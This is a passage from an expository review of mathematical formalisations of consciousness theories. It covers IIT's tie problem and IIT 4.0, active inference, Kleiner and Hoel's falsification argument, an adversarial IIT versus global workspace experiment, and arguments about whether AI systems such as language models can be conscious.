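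Hanson and Walker measured the effect of ties by modifying PyPhi to follow every tied option instead of choosing one. For a network of two logic gates, an AND and an OR, they found 83 possible values of Φ, some zero and some positive, so the theory's definitions imply that the network both is and isn't conscious. For a three-element model of the yeast cell cycle, they found 244 values between 0 and 0.83, where the published value was 0.09. Of the ten published systems they checked, only the pair of elements that copy each other had a unique Φ.

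They also examined four proposed remedies. PyPhi takes the largest tied purview, but if several are the same size, it takes the first on its list. Choosing the smallest can also leave a tie. Krohn and Ostwald also suggested a modified Φ that adds up the tied values, which is unique but discards the probability distributions that are supposed to describe what the experience is like. Moon proposed selecting none of the tied purviews, which gives Φ = 0 for the AND and OR gates even though they clearly influence each other.

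It is less clear how often ties would occur in a brain. *Mechanism Integrated Information*, a 2021 paper from Tononi's group, predicts that they will be "exceedingly rare" in physical systems whose connections vary in strength. The example supports this. If B copies A with 90% reliability and C with 80%, then B scores 0.4 while C and BC score 0.3, so B is the only core. Hanson and Walker argue that ties become more common as systems grow, but their argument relies on a miscount. They assume that there are at most n² ways to distribute n equal units of probability over n states, but for four states there are 35 ways, not 16 or fewer.

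Even if such cases were rare, some of the difficulty would remain. If B's reliability falls from just above C's to just below it, A's core effect jumps from B to C. Zanardi and colleagues found such jumps in their quantum version, where a small change in how far two qubits swap can cause a sudden change in Φ.

### IIT 4.0 and other later work

IIT 4.0 changes the order of the calculation by first using a measure of the whole system's integration to find the conscious part, then working out that part's internal causes and effects. Φ, which used to measure the distance between a system and its cut version, is now the sum of the φ values of those causes and effects and of the relations among them.

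Albantakis and colleagues also give explicit rules for ties. If overlapping systems tie for the highest integration, none of them qualifies, and the next best system that is unique does. If purviews tie, the one that gives the system the greatest Φ wins. This usually favours larger purviews, so it would tend to select BC in the example with B and C. The rule follows from the theory's principle that "what exists is what exists the most", so it is less arbitrary than a software default. Some highly symmetrical systems may still have ties. Albantakis and colleagues hold that the remaining options generally have identical structures from the system's own point of view, but they give no proof.

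Other researchers have used Kleiner and Tull's formalisation mainly as a clearer introduction to the theory. Sergeant-Perthuis, Yan and colleagues build on it directly in *Integrated Information Theory (IIT) with Simple Maths* (2024). They praise how it separates IIT's general features from the details of each version, but find it too sophisticated for many readers. Their account requires only basic probability theory and covers effects but not causes or quantum systems. *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (2023) cites Kleiner and Tull's formalisation alongside the work of Zanardi and colleagues.

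Tull and Kleiner had hoped to define a category of physical systems and a category of experience spaces, with the theory as a functor from the first to the second. A functor would assign each system a space of experiences and turn each process between two systems into a map between their experiences, in a way that respects how processes combine. They left this as future work and expected it to require changes to the algorithm itself. They also wanted axioms that would determine which repertoires count as causes and effects, since their general definition places almost no restriction on them.

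*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* suggests replacing the search for a maximum with a universal property, a concept from category theory. A universal property picks out an object by its relations to all the others, and any two objects that satisfy it are equivalent, so a tie would make no difference. *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness* (2024) returns to category theory and likens IIT's link between physical systems and cause-effect structures to a functor, but describes the comparison as neither definitive nor prescriptive.

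## What exact definitions do for comparing and testing theories

Two theories of consciousness are hard to compare when one consists of equations and the other describes brain anatomy. In their 2020 proposal, Kleiner and colleagues planned to treat other leading theories as they had treated IIT, as maps from physical systems to experiences. They would start with predictive processing, which holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. They would then turn to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when a widespread brain network broadcasts it.

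For predictive processing, they planned two maps. The first would take a system to the generative model (its internal account of what causes its sensations) with the lowest "free energy", roughly its long-run prediction error. The second would take that model to the content of the system's experience.

Global workspace theory had no equations, so the group drafted two conditions. First, a system must contain a set of processors with only feed-forward connections, and a separate workspace with links to and from every component. Second, the workspace must represent only one component's state at a time. If both conditions hold, the system is conscious of whatever the workspace represents. These draft conditions are very permissive, since a hub linked in both directions to two light detectors, and to itself, could qualify by copying one detector at a time. The group expected to refine the conditions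 and had yet to define "represents".

The larger aim was to unify the theories. The group thought one category of systems could serve them all, but expected it to be harder to find one for experiences. Global workspace researchers mostly study whether a person consciously perceives a stimulus, while IIT is meant to describe the whole experience and predictive processing deals with its content. The theories might therefore describe complementary aspects of consciousness. Putting them in a common format is not enough to show whether they do, because maps into two different spaces of experience cannot agree or conflict until someone specifies how the spaces are related.

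### What came of the plan

Predictive processing was the next theory to get a full treatment, in the 2023 paper by Tull and colleagues. The paper covers active inference, the branch of predictive processing that Karl Friston and collaborators developed to explain action as well as perception.

In active inference, an agent chooses what to do by answering an odd question: given what I observe now, and supposing that I will get the future I prefer, which policy am I following? A policy is a course of action. The exact answer multiplies three numbers for each policy: how habitual it is, how probable it makes the present observation, and how well the future it leads to fits the agent's preferences. Calculating the last two means summing over every possible hidden state of the world, which is impractical, so the agent approximates:

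plan(π) = softmax(log E(π) − F(π) − G(π))

- E(π) is the probability the agent gives policy π out of habit.
- F(π), the variational free energy, measures how badly the policy accounts for the present observation, given the agent's best guess about the hidden states.
- G(π), the expected free energy, adds the mismatch between predicted and preferred observations to the uncertainty that would remain about the observations even if the agent knew the hidden states.

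The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total to give probabilities. Suppose habit alone would give staying in a probability of 0.8 and going out 0.2, F is the same for both, and G is 2 for staying in and 0 for going out. The weights are then 0.8 × e⁻² ≈ 0.11 for staying in and 0.2 for going out, so the plan gives them probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65.

Researchers already used this formula widely. They usually justified it by treating G as part of the agent's prior beliefs, but the agent can calculate G only after inferring the present state. Tull and colleagues instead draw the exact calculation as a diagram and replace its two impractical parts with e^(−F) and e^(−G).

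They say the approximations still need bounds, and a small example shows why. Suppose an agent will see either red or green and prefers neither. One policy always leads to red, the other leads to each colour half the time, and in both cases the hidden state determines the colour. The exact calculation gives both policies a score of 1/2. But e^(−G) is 1/2 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so the formula makes the second twice as likely if the policies have equal habits and equal F. The example also contradicts the paper's statement that e^(−G) is bounded above by the exact value.

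The paper's other main result is that free energy adds up across the parts of a model. If one part feeds into another, the total is the sum of their free energies, with the second part's beliefs about its input serving as the first part's observation. Tull and colleagues conclude that an agent can minimise free energy overall by minimising it within each part. The parts still have to coordinate, because the second part may infer a cause that explains its own data slightly better but is very unlikely under the first part, which raises the total. Researchers normally handle this with "message-passing" algorithms, which the paper leaves for future work.

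It also leaves consciousness for future work. In August 2024, Kleiner wrote that predictive processing is not itself a theory of consciousness, still listed global workspace theory among the non-formal theories, and said that a full version of IIT as a functor was not available. The summary of his doctoral thesis, *Topics in mathematical consciousness science* (Kleiner, 2025), lists exact structures for IIT and active inference, but no global workspace map and no link from free energy to experience. By these accounts, IIT is the only one of the three theories that the group has formalized all the way from systems to experiences.

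Kleiner's example of unification is the Conscious Turing Machine of Manuel and Lenore Blum, which combines ideas from global workspace theory, predictive processing and other theories. The Blums built a new model instead of translating the existing theories so that their claims could be compared.

Holly Andersen argues that consciousness itself does too little to constrain the group's mathematics. Her criticism also applies to the active inference paper, whose diagrams are designed to fit an existing theory of cognition. She also told Stuart that any such project is "on the hook for empirical adequacy to the phenomenon being modelled." A common language may show where two theories disagree, but researchers would still have to test them to find out which is right.

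### When prediction and inference come apart

Kleiner worked on testing with Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist then at Tufts University. Tull did not co-author the resulting paper or the pair's later work on the subject. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) starts from the fact that experimenters cannot observe someone else's experience directly. A test therefore compares the experience a theory predicts from data about the system's internal workings, such as a brain scan, with the experience the experimenter infers from reports or behaviour, such as a button press. If the theory predicts that someone sees a cat and the person reports a dog, either the prediction or the inference is wrong.

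Suppose that someone could replace this system with another that gives the same reports but works differently inside, so that the theory makes an incompatible prediction. Kleiner and Hoel call this a substitution. Because the reports are the same, the inference is too, so it can match at most one of the two predictions. The prediction and the inference must therefore disagree for at least one of the systems.

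There is a substitution for every possible report if two conditions hold: the data used for prediction and the data used for inference can vary independently, and for any prediction the theory makes, it also makes an incompatible one for some other system. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is already falsified or every inference from reports is wrong.

A theory can avoid this by making its predictions depend entirely on the reports. A behaviourist might say, for instance, that a system is conscious of whatever it reports. Prediction and inference then always change together. Someone could find out whether the theory ever conflicts with the reports just by checking the list of possible reports, so an experiment would add nothing. Kleiner and Hoel think this arguably applies to versions of global workspace theory that equate consciousness with information available for report.

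Physics mostly avoids the dilemma because it has separate ways to measure the two things a theory connects. To test a theory that relates temperature to the motion of molecules, a physicist can measure the motion and, separately, measure the temperature with a thermometer. In consciousness research as usually practised, the physical system produces both sets of data, and nobody has an instrument that measures experience separately.

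### The unfolding argument and its replies

Kleiner and Hoel generalised the "unfolding argument" that Adrien Doerig, Aaron Schurger, Kathryn Hess and Michael Herzog made against IIT in 2019. The argument compares feed-forward networks with recurrent ones, whose loops let earlier activity affect later activity.

A recurrent network can receive three signals in turn, each 0 or 1, and output whether the number of 1s was odd. It does this by keeping a single running answer and flipping it whenever a 1 arrives. A feed-forward network can give the same output for every sequence of three signals by using three layers, each of which combines the previous layer's answer with the next signal.

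The same method can turn a much larger recurrent network into a feed-forward one that behaves the same way over a fixed period. IIT can give the original a positive Φ, but it gives the copy zero, as it does any purely feed-forward system. If the original reports seeing a face, so does the copy, and an experimenter who trusts such reports must infer the same experience in both. Doerig and colleagues concluded that IIT is either false or outside science.

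A defender of IIT can reply that the copy's reports are misleading. This reply also exposes a gap in the general theorem. Kleiner and Hoel treat an inference from a given report as equally right or wrong, whichever system produced the report. But "I see a face" might be true when a person says it and false when a feed-forward copy does. Some inferences would then be right, and IIT could still be true.

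A defender of this reply could trust reports only from humans, because they share a biology. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would discard evidence from animals. If an octopus behaved as though in pain and a theory predicted that it felt nothing, the behavior could not count against the theory. They also suspect that substitutions are possible within human brains. For example, magnetic pulses might change internal activity without changing a report. That would be a more serious problem for IIT than an artificial copy, but they give no actual case.

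Another reply is that reports are not the only evidence. Supporters of IIT can judge it partly by how well it fits the general structure of experience, as Niccolò Negro did in defending it in 2020. Kleiner and Hoel answer that this could replace testing only if the structure of experience led to exactly one theory, and critics have argued that it does not lead uniquely to IIT. They are right that fit with human experience does not settle what other systems experience, but it can still count as evidence even if it cannot single out one theory. Some experiments replace speech with involuntary eye movements, but this does not avoid the argument, because researchers first have to match the movements to reports.

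Ganesh (2020) disputes the argument's scope in *No Substitute for Functionalism*. Using examples from neural networks and simple computing machines, he argues that no substitutions exist for a broad class of functionalist theories, which explain consciousness by what a system does. These theories would still have to avoid the opposite problem, in which predictions depend entirely on reports.

Kleiner and Hoel see two ways forward. One is to find theories or methods of inference in which prediction and inference depend on each other only partly. The other is for a theory to hold that experience itself changes what happens physically. Kleiner has since argued that a theory must explain why reports reflect experience at all. He requires at least "dynamical relevance", meaning that consciousness must make some difference to how a system's states change, compared with the scientific model the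 theory builds on. He stresses that this is compatible with consciousness being physical, since current models of the brain may leave out a physical process.

### Testing two theories in human brains

Actual experiments have produced clashes without unusual substitutes. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested IIT against global workspace theory in 256 people. Supporters of both theories helped design the study and agreed in advance what would count as a failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

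Participants watched for occasional targets among clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The theories made different predictions about the posterior cortex, at the back of the brain, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

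| Question | IIT | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Predicted the posterior cortex, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex. The results agreed. | Predicted that the prefrontal cortex also holds it. The researchers found category there, but not identity, and only weak signs of orientation. |
| What happens while the picture stays visible? | Predicted sustained posterior activity. It met the agreed criteria, but information about orientation faded. | Predicted bursts of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and disappears. The second burst was missing. |
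| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted sustained synchrony within the posterior cortex. The researchers found only brief synchrony. | Predicted brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and areas that respond to a category. The agreed measure did not support this, but an exploratory one did. |

None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts in the main analysis. Many responded strongly when a picture appeared, so weak signals are unlikely to explain the missing second burst. The evidence against IIT's sustained synchrony is less secure, because only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas involved. Support for sustained activity was also weak, since only 25 of 657 posterior electrodes tracked how long the picture lasted.

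None of this tested the formalism that Kleiner and Tull rewrote. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they tested where and when each theory predicts the relevant brain activity. They did not derive their predictions by calculating Φ for a brain. A supporter of IIT could therefore give up the prediction about synchrony and keep every equation. Exact definitions would help here only if someone could also derive predictions about brain recordings from them.

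The study's researchers declined to name a winner. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the results did not fully support either theory's central prediction, and supporters of global workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of the same theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers will have to rely on behaviour instead of verbal reports.

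### Applying the arguments to AI

Kleiner's thesis contains two theorems on whether AI systems can be conscious. The first uses dynamical relevance. Engineers design and check computer chips to follow the intended computation and suppress any deviation from it. If consciousness must make a difference beyond that computation, it cannot do so on such a chip, so present AI systems cannot be conscious.

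Someone who thinks consciousness is a computation would reject that premise, because on this view consciousness affects the chip through the computation. According to the second theorem, such a computation could not be a Turing computation, the kind ordinary computers perform. It would have to be what Geoffrey Hinton calls "mortal computation", which is tied to one piece of hardware and cannot survive its loss.

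In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) applies the earlier dilemma to systems such as ChatGPT. A deployed language model's internal connections are fixed, so in principle an enormous lookup table could give the same output for every input. If a theory counts the model as conscious but not the table, replacing one with the other falsifies the theory. If the theory counts both as conscious because they behave alike, its predictions depend only on behaviour and it is trivial. Hoel concludes that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory could count today's language models as conscious, and therefore that they are not.

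He extends the argument to functionalist theories by replacing a program with the shortest one that does the same job. A theory faces a clash if it treats the two programs differently, but if it always treats them alike, it depends only on what the program does.

In his view, the disproof does not apply to human brains because they keep learning. Each experience changes how they will respond later, so a fixed copy cannot substitute for them. He suggests that a theory based on continual learning could avoid both halves of the dilemma, and that his disproof might not apply to an AI system that learned continually.

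The weakest step is the last one, from "no testable theory could count this system as conscious" to "this system is not conscious". This inference requires the truth about consciousness to fit a theory that scientists can test. Hoel states his assumption that a robust scientific theory exists, but someone who doubts this could accept the rest of his argument and remain undecided about whether the system is conscious. His disproof also has the same gap as the unfolding argument, because a theory that distinguishes a language model from a lookup table is false only if identical outputs are equally good evidence of experience in both.
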